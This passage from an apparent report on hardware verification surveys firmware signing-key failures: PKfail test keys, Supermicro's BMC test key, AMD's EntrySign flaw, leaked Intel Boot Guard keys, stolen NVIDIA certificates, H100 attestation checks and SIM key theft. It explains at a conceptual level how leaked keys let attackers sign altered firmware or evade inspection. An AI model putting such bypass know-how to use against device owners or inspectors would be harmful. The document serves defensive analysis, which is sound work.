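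The Platform Key is unrelated to the signature on the firmware itself, as heise online's *UEFI Secure Boot* points out, so PKfail didn't break any hardware root of trust. It happened one layer higher, but the same mistake could equally happen with a key hash in fuses. Researchers have been able to study the Platform Key version much more thoroughly because anyone can read a Platform Key out of a firmware file.

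Most computer makers buy their firmware from a few specialist companies, such as American Megatrends International (AMI). AMI's reference code came with a sample Platform Key so that customers could build and test their products. Customers were supposed to replace it with their own key, ideally from an HSM. Several companies were often involved between AMI and the finished computer, and each could assume that another would replace the key. AMI had put "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP" in the certificates' name fields, but CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) notes that no automatic safeguard kept such keys out of finished products.

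An attacker with administrator access to a machine and the private half of its Platform Key can approve their own code to run before the operating system, even with Secure Boot on. Binarly, a firmware security company, demonstrated this with a harmless program on a Gigabyte computer, under both Windows 11 and Linux. Malware installed this way could survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

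### How far the test keys spread

For *PKfail* (2024), Binarly searched a collection of firmware images covering more than a decade and all the major makers. The collection held about 80,000 images, according to Matrosov and Pagani's later *PKfail* talk. More than 10% of the images contained an untrusted Platform Key, as did 8% of those from the previous four years. The oldest affected image was from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024. Binarly counted 22 different test keys.

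The number of affected products is less certain. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) quotes a figure of 813, while Binarly's report gives almost 850. Neither the product count nor the image count shows how many computers were at risk, since sales may differ greatly between models and a maker may publish many images for the same model.

Unrelated manufacturers shipped the same keys. One key appeared in products from Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, and Binarly found it in both gaming laptops and server motherboards. The key's certificate expired in November 2021, but new firmware still contained it in June 2024. The expiry made no difference because, according to CERT/CC, UEFI firmware only checks whether a key is in its database.

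The industry had also been warned in 2016, when researchers reported an AMI test key in Lenovo computers (CVE-2016-5247). The number of affected images kept rising for a while, fell between 2017 and 2020, and then rose again. Binarly suggests that the industry may have forgotten the problem. In 2019 the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes updates for many makers, began to search firmware for the two warning phrases, but the search failed whenever the maker had compressed the part of the file that contained the key.

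After publishing its findings, Binarly opened a website where anyone could upload firmware for a check. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that by September 2024 Binarly had found untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 images. The affected images came from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines as well as ordinary computers. By October 2025 the count was 1,380 of 13,125. Nearly a fifth of the images uploaded between those dates were affected, perhaps because by then people mostly uploaded firmware they already suspected.

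AMI told CERT/CC that it provides test keys for development, not production, and CERT/CC lists the company as not affected. AMI's statement is correct but leaves out that the company chose to distribute code that would build a working product with the sample key still in it. Binarly at first believed that AMI's two main competitors, Phoenix and Insyde, had a mechanism to prevent this. The uploads cast doubt on that, because 61 images contained an Insyde test key from 2011, and some were for devices still on the market. Phoenix told CERT/CC that every firmware supplier had at some point had a customer fail to replace test keys.

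Publicity seems to have worked after labels failed. In May, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) reported in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that Binarly's repeat scan had found no affected device released so far that year. In an October presentation with the same title, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) softened this to "almost no" affected firmware. Both results concern new releases. A computer sold with a test key in 2019 still has it unless the owner has installed an update.

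### When the AMI key leaked

No public leak has been reported for most of the 22 private keys, but they are still unsafe because AMI shared its test keys with many business partners. One key did leak, and any attacker could then use it against the 364 products in which Binarly had found it.

The best evidence dates this leak to January 2023, though some sources give 2018 or 2022. According to Matrosov and Pagani's talk, the key leaked through a GitHub repository that a user created on January 18, 2023 and deleted in May, and AMI had the remaining copies removed on June 6. The repository contained AMI's reference code and code from AAEON, a hardware manufacturer. The private key was in an encrypted file, but the password had only four characters.

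The key first appeared in shipped firmware in April 2018, and Dark Reading's *Millions of Devices Vulnerable to 'PKFail' Secure Boot Bypass Issue* gives that year for the leak itself. Binarly's summary page, *PKFail*, could cause the same confusion because it describes a leak "stemming back to 2018". The timeline in Binarly's first report gives 2022, and Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) quotes an article that dates the code to December 2022. Developers often record changes on their own computers before publishing them, so the code could carry a December date and still have become public in January.

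Attackers had about 18 months to use the leaked key before Binarly's warning, rather than the six years they would have had if it had leaked in 2018. In the five years before the leak, the danger came from people at AMI and its partners who already had the key.

### Supermicro's disputed test key

Binarly next searched the firmware of baseboard management controllers, small computers on server motherboards that let administrators control a machine remotely, even when its main processor is off. It found a key labelled "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST" in firmware from the server maker Supermicro.

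The controller checks its firmware in three steps, as described in Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024). Code in read-only memory checks a first loader, which checks a second loader, which checks everything else. Each step accepts a signature from any of several keys, so it is only as secure as its least protected key. Binarly ran the firmware in an emulator and confirmed that the test key was on the list of accepted keys for one of the two later steps. Its analysis of the code showed the same for the other.

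It matters more whether the first step also accepts the test key, because the keys for that step are stored in fuses. Binarly had no physical device, so it couldn't read the fuses. But it found several older images in which Supermicro had signed the first loader with the test key. Those images would start only if the first step accepted that key, so Binarly thinks there is a good chance that it does on at least some models. Binarly listed 28 models whose firmware contained the key.

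Supermicro rejected the report in July 2024, a month after receiving it, on two main grounds. It said the controller verifies the whole image with the production key before using the test key on any part, so the test key can't get altered firmware accepted. It also said the test key is secure despite its name, because the key meets the relevant US standard and the company strictly controls access to it.

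Binarly answered that the first point might be true, but that it had seen no evidence for it, and the usual read-only code for this type of controller checks only the first loader. On the second point, it agreed that the key was strong and had not leaked, so nobody outside the company can currently exploit the problem. But it doubted that Supermicro protected both keys equally. The production key probably came from an HSM and is valid for 15 years, while the test key probably didn't and is valid for almost 50, until 2070. Matrosov and Pagani found in May 2025 that the latest firmware still contained the test key.

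Binarly has the better case, though it hasn't proved that an attack would work. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, describes how Binarly repeatedly got altered images past Supermicro's signature check for updates, without any private key, before a fix in January 2026. The check in read-only memory is separate, but these bypasses are a reason not to take Supermicro's description of it on trust. Supermicro could settle much of the argument by publishing the read-only code and a list of the public keys in the fuses, neither of which needs to be secret.

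Test material in a product isn't always dangerous. Matrosov and Pagani also found Intel debug certificates on devices that several manufacturers released between 2019 and December 2024. The certificates belong to a program that checks the integrity of some highly privileged firmware. The researchers compared the debug version of that program with the most similar release version. They found the two equivalent, apart from one extra value that the release version reads, and concluded that this was not a security issue. Anyone who finds a test label still has to work out what the key or certificate can authorize.

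### EntrySign: an example key in AMD processors

In the EntrySign case, the sample value was in the processors themselves. Processors contain microcode, a low-level layer that determines how they carry out some instructions. AMD can fix faults by issuing microcode patches, and its processors are supposed to accept only patches that AMD has signed.

As in secure boot, the processor checks the public key supplied with the patch against a stored hash, then uses that key to check the signature on a hash of the patch. AMD computed both hashes with CMAC, which is a message authentication code rather than an ordinary hash function and so depends on a secret key.

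Unlike an ordinary hash function, CMAC uses a secret key, and it isn't a safe hash against someone who has that key. That person can follow the calculation, change the message, and work out a correction that restores the original final value. Google's researchers did this for both hashes, according to a write-up quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. Without AMD's private key, they made new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and a patch of their own that shared a signature with a message AMD had signed.

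They did need the CMAC key, which they obtained from an old first-generation AMD Zen processor. The key was an example from SP 800-38B, a document by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes such examples so that programmers can check their code. AMD kept using the key until at least the fourth Zen generation.

Matrosov and Pagani's presentation treats the example key as the root cause. Google more convincingly blames the use of CMAC as a hash, because every processor needs the same CMAC key to check the same patches. Anyone who extracted a random key from one chip could have attacked all the others, and Google thought it safe to assume that this would happen eventually, so a better key would only have delayed the attack. The researchers also seem to have had the key before they recognized it. In a follow-up message on an Openwall mailing list (2025), Solar Designer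 suggests that AMD's engineers didn't realize the key had to be secret, in which case a standard, well-tested value would have seemed a sensible choice.

The attack requires administrator rights on the machine and lets the attacker change what the processor's instructions do, for example by making its random number generator always return 4. Those rights are hard for an outsider to get, but the company that runs a data centre already has them. SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from that company. Google held back the details for a month so that customers could re-establish trust in their protected workloads. Under an agreement between states, the host party would be in the same position as the data-centre company.

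Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix that December. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function and updates the security processor's firmware so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load a patch. According to *EntrySign* (spq, 2025), the flaw affected processors from the original Zen to Zen 5. AMD had patched only some of them by the time of a later conference talk, *The Angry Path to Zen* (Kollenda), and the speaker was still using unpatched machines for research.

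### Why ordinary tests miss these mistakes

Firmware signed with a sample key starts and updates just as it would with a real key, and the device still rejects files with damaged signatures. A key is unsafe if the wrong people have a copy, but nothing in the key itself shows this. A machine with a blank fuse also runs normally, because it starts without checking the firmware's signature.

Factories mostly test whether a product works. To find these faults, they would also have to test whether it rejects firmware it shouldn't run. Trying to start altered firmware would have exposed the blank AMD fuses immediately. The same test would miss a test key left in the device, because the device would still reject firmware without a valid signature. To find a test key, the tester has to try firmware signed with it, or list every key the device accepts and check where each one came from.

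| Case | Why the product passed normal tests | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's open manufacturing mode | The laptop works the same with the mode open | Reading the mode's status before shipping |
| AMD Platform Secure Boot | The machine starts without checking its firmware | Reading the fuses, or trying to start altered firmware |
| PKfail | The sample key does everything a real one would | Comparing the key in the finished firmware with the maker's own key |
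| Supermicro's test key | Firmware signed with the production key starts normally | Listing every key that each step accepts, including those in fuses |
| Intel's debug certificates | The debug program does almost the same as the release version | Checking who issued the certificate |
| EntrySign | The processor accepts AMD's genuine patches | Having a cryptographer review the design |

Most of these checks take little effort, and the maker could automate them. Searching for warning labels is the least reliable, since it works only if someone added a label and the search can read it. A better method is to compare public keys across products from unrelated companies. Two makers that each generated their own key would never end up with the same one, so a match shows that the key came from a common supplier. The supplier could prevent the problem by leaving out the sample key, so that the firmware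 wouldn't build until the customer provided their own.

EntrySign is the exception because the factory made the processors as AMD had designed them. Comparing the CMAC key with published examples would have shown that it was public, but AMD might then have replaced it with a random key and kept the flawed design.

An inspecting party can find these flaws more easily than a copied secret. They usually affect every unit of a model, so examining a few finished chips would often be enough. It is much harder to tell whether a flaw was deliberate. A host party that wanted to bypass its own secure boot could leave a test key in place on purpose and, if caught, point out that Dell, HP and Lenovo had all done the same by accident.

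## Leaked firmware signing keys

Between 2022 and 2025, three leaks also exposed private keys that several computer makers were using to sign firmware for Intel-based computers. The first came from a code repository linked to a contractor that builds laptops for Lenovo, the second from an attack on the Taiwanese manufacturer MSI, and the third from Clevo, which makes laptops for other brands. All three included keys for Intel's Boot Guard. Anyone with such a key can sign altered firmware that the affected computers will accept as their maker's own.

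### The four links of Boot Guard

Boot Guard starts with a program that Intel writes and signs, called the Authenticated Code Module. As Intel (2024) explains in a white paper, the processor's microcode authenticates this module and loads it into an internal cache to run. The module then checks the computer maker's firmware before the processor runs any of it. The developer guide *Intel® Boot Guard* describes a chain with four links:

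1. **The fused hash.** Fuses in the chipset hold the hash of the computer maker's public key.
2. **The Key Manifest.** This is a small signed file in flash memory. Intel's module checks that the file's public key matches the fused hash, then uses that key to check the signature. The file contains the hash of a second public key.
3. **The Boot Policy Manifest.** Intel's module checks this second signed file in the same way, but against the hash in the Key Manifest. The file contains the hash of the first block of firmware.
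4. **The first block of firmware.** Intel's module hashes this block and compares the result with the Boot Policy Manifest. If the two match, the block runs.

Intel's module checks only the first block of the firmware because checking all of it would take too long. That block then has to check the rest, using a method that each maker designs for itself.

When a firmware check fails, strict settings halt the machine, while looser ones report the error and let it start anyway, according to *Hardware assisted root of trust mechanism and coreboot internals* (2021), by an engineer at the firmware company 9elements. Operators of very large data centres often prefer the looser settings so that administrators can still run diagnostics on a faulty server. An attacker could start altered firmware on such a server without any key, although anyone who looked would see the error.

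The chain has two signed files because the company that owns the hardware may not be the one that supplies its firmware. 9elements explains that the owner's key goes into the fuses, and the owner then signs a Key Manifest naming the current supplier's key. To change suppliers, the owner signs a new manifest. Binarly's *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022) describes a second benefit. A maker can use one Key Manifest key for a whole product series and a different Boot Policy key for each model, so a leaked Boot Policy key affects only one model.

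Makers don't always use separate keys for the two files. Binarly found that Lenovo used one key for both in some ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre desktops, so anyone who stole the key for the Boot Policy Manifest would also have the key that matches the fuses.

### What someone can do with each key

The Key Manifest key is the most valuable, because its holder doesn't need any of the maker's other Boot Guard keys. They can generate their own Boot Policy key, sign a Key Manifest that names it, and then approve any initial boot block. The Key Manifest public key still matches the fuses, so Intel's module accepts the whole chain. Since nobody can rewrite the fuses, Binarly advises treating the affected machines as if they had no Boot Guard.

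An attacker who has only a Boot Policy key can approve an altered first block on machines whose Key Manifest names that key. The maker can respond with an update that names a new key, but the old Key Manifest still has a valid signature, so an attacker could restore it unless a security version number prevents this.

A computer's existing firmware or update software uses image-signing keys to check that an update is genuine before installing it. Binarly's founder, Alex Matrosov, said that someone with these keys could deliver malicious firmware through MSI's normal update tools, according to Wccftech's *MSI Breach Leaks Intel BootGuard & OEM Image Signing Keys*. They would also need a Boot Guard key to change the first block of firmware.

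| Leaked key | What it approves | What an attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Key Manifest key | The Boot Policy key, and through it any first block | A way to write to the flash chip |
| Boot Policy key | The first block of firmware | A way to write to the flash chip, and a Key Manifest that names this key |
| Image-signing key | Firmware updates | A way to start an update on the machine, and a Boot Guard key if the first block changes |
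| Intel OEM key | Debugging access and some firmware on certain platforms | Access to a machine that accepts the key |

An attacker cannot break into a computer over the internet with one of these keys alone. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) notes that an attacker has to write to the flash chip, through physical access or a privileged software update mechanism. The attacker would therefore usually have to break into the computer first. The leaked key would then let them keep their access beneath the operating system, even if the owner reinstalled it.

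### The MSI theft

In the spring of 2023, an extortion group called Money Message attacked MSI, a maker of motherboards and computers. The group said it had taken 1.5 terabytes of source code, private keys, firmware and databases, and demanded $4 million, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. MSI confirmed the attack in a filing with the Taiwan Stock Exchange in April. It refused to pay and maintained that the theft was no real threat to its business, according to TechRadar's *Intel investigating BootGuard security key leak following MSI hack*. The group then began publishing the data.

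MSI had already urged customers to download firmware only from its official website, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023). This was sensible because a file signed with a stolen key would pass for a genuine update wherever it came from.

Matrosov and Pagani later listed what the published data contained:

- four Boot Guard private keys, affecting 116 MSI devices
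- 27 image-signing keys, affecting 57 MSI products
- one Intel OEM key, affecting 14 devices from several manufacturers

MSI had about one image-signing key for every two products, so the theft of a single key would have done little damage. But the thieves got 27 at once, so splitting the keys this way did little to limit the harm.

Some reports give 166 products for the Boot Guard keys instead of 116. The higher figure was in an early list from Binarly, which TechRadar's *The MSI data breach might have leaked some very important Intel code* quoted. Several other outlets printed 116 from the start, but Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) repeated 166 that July. Matrosov and Pagani used 116 in 2025 without commenting on the change. The numbers differ by a single digit, so 166 was probably a typing error. Wccftech's headline gave a total of over 200 devices, apparently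 the sum of 57 and 166, which would double-count any product that used both kinds of key.

### The Intel OEM key

Binarly considered the OEM key more powerful than a Boot Guard key. The OEM key is linked to a debugging feature called Orange Unlock. A chip normally blocks debugging, but an "orange" state opens the computer maker's parts of the system to it, and a "red" state lets Intel debug everything. Someone with the OEM key can sign a token for the orange state and then use a USB connection to control what the processor runs. On platforms that use the OEM key, it is also used to approve the Boot Policy Manifest and some of the power management and sensor firmware.

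Binarly detected this key on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs, and found another copy of the private half in ASUS source code. But it thought the key might be left over from development, in which case finished hardware should reject it. It is therefore not certain that all 14 devices would accept the key.

### The dispute over who was affected

Binarly's first statements about the MSI leak were much broader than its later counts. On May 5, 2023, Matrosov wrote that the leak affected "the entire ecosystem" and that Boot Guard might not be effective on certain devices with Intel's 11th, 12th and 13th generation processors. Binarly named Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro among the affected companies.

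Intel and Supermicro responded within days, in statements published in ServeTheHome's *Intel BootGuard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked* (2023). Intel said that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys and that "these are not Intel signing keys." Supermicro said that, based on its review so far, its products were not affected.

The later counts partly reconcile these statements. Matrosov and Pagani attribute all 116 devices with MSI's Boot Guard keys to MSI, and list Supermicro and Intel products under the 2022 leak. Supermicro may therefore have been right about the MSI data, even though some of its products used a leaked Boot Guard key.

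The fused hash belongs to one computer maker, so a stolen Key Manifest key works only on machines with that hash. A leak of Intel's own key for the Authenticated Code Module could have affected Boot Guard on every maker's machines. Intel's statement covers only the Boot Guard keys and doesn't explain why the OEM key from MSI's data was also on devices from five other brands.

### The LC/FC repository

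In autumn 2022, a GitHub user published six gigabytes of firmware code and tools for Alder Lake, Intel's 12th generation platform. The repository contained Intel's reference code, a version by the firmware supplier Insyde, and Lenovo's own version. More than half a year later, Binarly found that the leak affected real products.

According to CPO Magazine, the account appeared to belong to an employee of LC Future Center (LC/FC), a Chinese company that builds some of Lenovo's laptops, though nobody had confirmed the source. Matrosov and Pagani wrote in 2025 that it was still unclear whether the user had made a mistake or acted maliciously.

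Intel said that a third party appeared to have leaked its code. In a statement quoted in CNCF TAG Security's *Intel’s Alder Lake BIOS leaked*, it added that it didn't expect new vulnerabilities, because its security doesn't depend on hiding information. That reasoning is reasonable for source code but not for the private keys also in the repository, which protect a computer only as long as they stay secret.

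In November 2022, Binarly reported that the repository included the keys for both manifests in four product lines, or eight keys in total. Binarly searched Lenovo's public firmware and found no product that used them. Intel's module in the leaked code had its debug flag set, so Binarly concluded that the keys were for development and would most likely never appear on devices in the field.

By July 2023 it had found one of them on Intel and Supermicro devices. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani counted five Boot Guard keys. They also counted 47 affected products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, including those affected by a sixth key, for sensor firmware. They don't explain why the number of Boot Guard keys fell from eight to five. They may have counted a key only once if it was used for both manifests.

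Binarly's first search covered only one maker's firmware. Before deciding that a leaked key is harmless, an investigator has to look for it in products from companies with no obvious connection to the leak.

### Keys inside a Clevo update

In the third case, the private keys leaked without an intrusion because Clevo had put them in a firmware update package that anyone could download. Thierry Laurion alerted Binarly in March 2025, after a discussion in an online forum. The package held about 400 megabytes of manuals, internal tools and firmware, according to Matrosov and Pagani. One of the programs contained the private keys for the Key Manifest and the Boot Policy Manifest, and the package also stored these keys unencrypted in ordinary files.

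Binarly searched its firmware collection and found 15 images that relied on these keys. Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025) lists 12 images for eight Gigabyte laptop models, one for a laptop sold under the XPG brand, and two with only a generic notebook name, although Matrosov and Pagani describe all 15 as Gigabyte firmware. The newest image dates from February 2025, the month before Binarly heard of the leak.

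CERT/CC published a warning about the flaw, CVE-2025-11577, in October 2025. Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package by then but had not announced a fix. CERT/CC listed 25 organizations that it had notified, and still listed the status of 18 of them, including Clevo and Gigabyte, as unknown.

| Leak | How the keys became public | Boot Guard private keys | Where Binarly found the leaked keys |
|---|---|---|---|
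| LC/FC, 2022 | Someone published a code repository | 5 | 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel |
| MSI, 2023 | An extortion group stole and published company data | 4 | 116 MSI devices |
| Clevo, 2025 | The company put them in a public update package | 2 | 15 firmware images, mostly for Gigabyte laptops |

In all three cases, the private keys were in files that people could copy along with everything else. An HSM would have prevented that. In Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* (2023), John Bambenek of the security company Netenrich recommended the more modest step of keeping private keys separate from source code as far as possible. This alone might have kept the keys out of the LC/FC repository, though MSI's attackers, who also took production databases, might still have obtained them.

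### How one company's key reaches several brands

Clevo sells computers under its own name and also produces laptops and firmware for other brands, as with the Gigabyte G5. A contractor that makes both the laptops and the firmware can use the same signing key for all its customers, which puts the same key hash in the fuses of computers from different brands. When the key leaks, each brand has a security problem that it didn't cause and can't fix without the contractor.

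A buyer therefore can't tell from the brand name whose key the computer trusts. The buyer would have to read the public key from the firmware and find out which company holds the matching private key. Binarly's scanning rules cover the first step by searching firmware for the public keys of leaked pairs, which is easy because makers store the manifests uncompressed.

The Boot Guard key shared by Intel and Supermicro devices is harder to explain. Binarly had never seen two computer makers share one before, and suggested that Intel might be generating keys for its customers, which would contradict Intel's statement that manufacturers generate their own. The key may instead have been a sample distributed with Intel's reference code that several companies failed to replace, as happened with PKfail. This would fit the debug flag that Binarly noticed in 2022, but the available evidence doesn't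 settle the question.

Using more keys would limit the damage from each leak. Lenovo generated 72 different Key Manifest keys between 2015 and late 2022, so losing one would affect only a small part of its product range. But Matrosov and Pagani say of UEFI keys that a large number is harder to track and protect.

### Why firmware from 2025 still used leaked keys

Matrosov and Pagani measured what share of the firmware released each year relied on a leaked Boot Guard key. The share peaked around 2023 because of the MSI and LC/FC leaks. Some firmware from 2025 was still affected, even without counting the Clevo keys.

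The makers had little choice but to keep using the leaked keys. Suppose a company sold a laptop in 2022 and its Key Manifest key leaked in 2023. If the company finds a security hole in the firmware in 2025, its update has to rely on the leaked key, because the laptop will accept only a Key Manifest whose key matches the hash from 2022. The company's only alternative is to stop issuing updates, which would leave the new hole open as well.

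The company could write a different hash into laptops it hasn't built yet, but it would then have two versions of the same model, and each would reject the other's firmware. Matrosov and Pagani sorted the images by release date, not by when the computers were built, so their figures don't show whether any maker kept fusing a leaked key into new machines.

### Exposure without a known attack

Anyone could have copied these keys, but the published accounts of the three leaks don't report an attack that used them. Binarly, CERT/CC and Dark Reading describe only what an attacker could do. Binarly also examined the firmware on MSI's public website and concluded that the intruders had not planted malicious code there. Wccftech thought it very likely that malicious firmware was already circulating, but this was a prediction.

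Security experts disagreed about how much the MSI leak mattered. Bud Broomhead, of the security company Viakoo, told Dark Reading that the threat to MSI devices was relatively low because an attack would take so many steps. Bambenek expected incidents to continue for years, since few people update their firmware.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-11577* (2025) lists the Clevo leak with a severity of 7.6 out of 10, but an estimated probability of only 0.00017, or about 1 in 6,000, that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days.

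Broomhead is probably right about ordinary criminals, who have easier ways to make money from a computer they have already broken into. A spy agency might find the extra work worthwhile for a few important machines, and its victims would be unlikely to notice, because the altered firmware would have a valid signature and run underneath any antivirus program. To find it, an investigator would have to compare the contents of the flash chip with the maker's published version, which hardly anyone does. The lack of reported attacks is therefore good evidence that nobody has used the keys on a large scale, but weak evidence that nobody has used them at all.

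### NVIDIA's stolen certificates

Criminals have used certificates stolen from NVIDIA to sign malware. In early 2022, an extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of the company's data. The first 20 gigabytes it released included two certificates for signing drivers and other programs, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Within days, researchers found malware signed with them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows could still be made to load the malware even though both certificates had expired.

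One of the certificates later appeared on a malicious driver linked to the attackers behind the Cuba ransomware. The driver was meant to shut down a victim's security software before the ransomware ran. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) describes how the attackers later signed closely related drivers with certificates from Chinese companies and got some signed through Microsoft's own approval process.

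These keys could make Windows trust a program, but they were not boot keys, so they couldn't make an NVIDIA chip accept altered firmware or help anyone forge an attestation report. They were still more useful to criminals than a Boot Guard key, because a signed driver can work on Windows computers from many manufacturers and doesn't require writing to a flash chip, whereas each Boot Guard key works only on particular models.

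They were also easier to deal with after the theft. Microsoft can add a malicious driver to a blocklist and update Windows computers with it, but a computer maker can't do the same for a key whose hash is in fuses. The theft shows that intruders could take signing material from a leading AI chip company, but it isn't evidence that they reached the keys for its chips' firmware.

### The PlayStation 5 boot keys

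On December 31, 2025, someone published what appeared to be secret keys from the processor of Sony's PlayStation 5, according to Notebookcheck (2026). The console's startup code uses these keys to process the bootloader, the next program to run. Sony can't change them on consoles it has already sold, because they are burned into the processor.

Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* notes that the keys would let outsiders decrypt and study the bootloader but wouldn't by themselves let anyone run unapproved software. It describes the leak as alleged, and Sony had not commented at the time. Some other coverage was less cautious and treated the console as essentially cracked.

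Decrypting firmware and signing it normally require different keys. A Sony console has to contain the decryption key to read its own bootloader, so a skilled attacker may eventually extract it, but the private signing key can stay with Sony. Someone with the decryption key can look for mistakes in the bootloader, and a serious one might let them take control of the console. Until they find one, the console should still reject a bootloader they have altered.

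### What an inspector could still rely on

The keys from the three Boot Guard leaks control computers with Intel processors, not AI chips. But if a firmware signing key for an AI chip leaked, a host party could use it much more easily than a criminal could, because it could easily write to the flash memory of its own machines.

A leak also makes it harder to assign blame for malicious firmware, because anyone could have signed it once the key was public. A host party that controlled the vendor could even arrange a leak and later blame strangers for the altered firmware.

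An inspecting party might still detect the firmware through attestation. In the newer version of Boot Guard that 9elements describes, Intel's module also measures the first block and stores the result in a TPM, a security component that can report its stored measurements to an outside checker. Intel signs the module with its own key, so someone who has only the computer maker's key can't stop it from recording an altered first block.

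## Copied device keys and forged attestation reports

Attestation can expose altered firmware only while the device key stays inside the chip. Spies, hobbyists and researchers have obtained such secrets, mostly from SIM cards, login tokens and phones.

### How a checker verifies an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that data centres use for AI, was the first GPU with a full confidential computing mode. This mode shields a customer's data from the company that runs the machine, and customers rely on attestation to check that the mode is on.

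In an H100, two keys share the work of a device key. The identity key is fixed in the hardware. At start-up the GPU also combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs the reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* sets out the check in detail, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that NVIDIA's software returns. Together they give this sequence:

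1. **Certificates.** The checker collects a chain of five certificates. Those for the attestation key and the identity key come from the GPU. The other three, called Provisioner, Model and Root, come from NVIDIA's driver. The checker swaps the root for its own stored copy, so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one, and then verifies each signature in the chain.
2. **Revocation.** The checker asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has withdrawn any of these certificates.
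3. **Challenge.** The checker sends a nonce. The GPU returns a report with the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of its driver and built-in firmware.
4. **Signature.** The checker verifies the report's signature with the public key in the attestation certificate. It also confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.
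5. **Reference measurements.** The checker downloads two signed files from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the built-in firmware. It verifies their signatures through a separate certificate chain, then compares their values with the measurements in the report.

If everything matches, the software returns a positive result and reports the GPU's model, a unique identifier, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. NVIDIA's list does not include the GPU's location or who has it.

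### The steps that rest on NVIDIA alone

The verifier chooses the nonce and can do all the calculations itself, but it relies on NVIDIA for which keys belong to real GPUs, which certificates are still valid, and which firmware is approved.

NVIDIA also offers a remote service that, according to its *Architecture Overview*, receives a GPU's evidence, compares it with the reference measurements and returns a signed verdict. A customer who uses it relies on NVIDIA to judge its own chips against its own measurements. Sokolov points out that attestation requires trust in the verifier's independence as well as in the vendor's endorsements, and this service is not independent of the vendor.

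Using a verifier that NVIDIA doesn't run helps only a little. Intel's competing verification service can examine GPU evidence with its own local software, but it still gets the reference measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA.

According to the IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, anyone can download the reference files from a public server, so an inspector could keep copies and would notice if NVIDIA later changed one. Revocation answers are harder to audit because they are live. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a real-time lookup in which the request identifies the certificate. An inspector who used it directly would have to accept NVIDIA's answer and would reveal which chip was being inspected and when.

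Some systems have a separate root-of-trust chip outside the GPU. NVIDIA (2026) explains in *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* that it doesn't support attestation certificates from anyone else for these chips, so an inspecting party couldn't certify them itself, although it might in principle be able to certify a Caliptra chip.

Outsiders can't fully examine the hardware either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* draws on NVIDIA's open driver code and experiments on an H100, but part of the start-up sequence happens inside the GPU, where the researchers couldn't observe it. They also scanned about 4 million register locations from the host computer, and 1,042 still returned values in confidential mode. NVIDIA publishes no specification that would explain them all, and the researchers asked the company to explain their purpose and why they need to stay accessible.

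### SIM keys copied on their way to phone companies

The largest reported theft of device secrets by governments involved SIM cards. Each card contains a secret key, and the phone company has a copy so that its network can recognize the card and encrypt the phone's traffic. Phone companies usually buy the cards from a specialist manufacturer, which writes a key to each card and sends the phone company a file of the batch's keys. The largest manufacturer, Gemalto, made about 2 billion cards a year.

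Citing secret documents from the whistleblower Edward Snowden, The Intercept (2015) reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart GCHQ had broken into Gemalto's network and were collecting SIM keys in bulk. The agencies read the emails of employees at card makers and phone companies to find the files of keys they sent each other, so they didn't need to open any cards. According to a GCHQ document from April 2010, many card makers sent these files with weak encryption, and occasionally with none.

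In one two-week trial, GCHQ went through the email of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys that it could match to phones in 10 countries. In another, six email addresses yielded 85,000 keys. By June 2010 it had 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia, a country whose phone companies weren't on its list of targets. The Intercept puts the total for a three-month period in the millions, compared with fewer than 400,000 in these examples.

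Gemalto (2015) replied six days after the article, accepting that an operation by the two agencies had probably happened. It said the attackers had reached only its office networks, where it didn't store SIM keys, and so could not have carried out a massive theft. It had introduced secure transfers with most customers by 2010. It also said that it had never sold cards to the Somali company, and that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges listed in one document had come from card suppliers.

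Gemalto's figures are good evidence that most of the keys came from elsewhere, mainly from phone companies' side of the exchange. Its claim that the break-in was limited is weaker, because GCHQ boasted in a slide of having the company's entire network, and Gemalto spent less than a week investigating events more than three years old. Gemalto had noticed two sophisticated attacks in the summer of 2010 but couldn't identify the attackers until the documents came out.

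The company also argued that copied keys threatened only 2G phones. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had told The Intercept that spies have other ways to listen to 2G calls but would need the keys for 3G and 4G. Green's argument is more convincing because the newer networks also calculate their encryption keys from the secret in the card, although some operators add secret values of their own.

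### The RSA SecurID seeds

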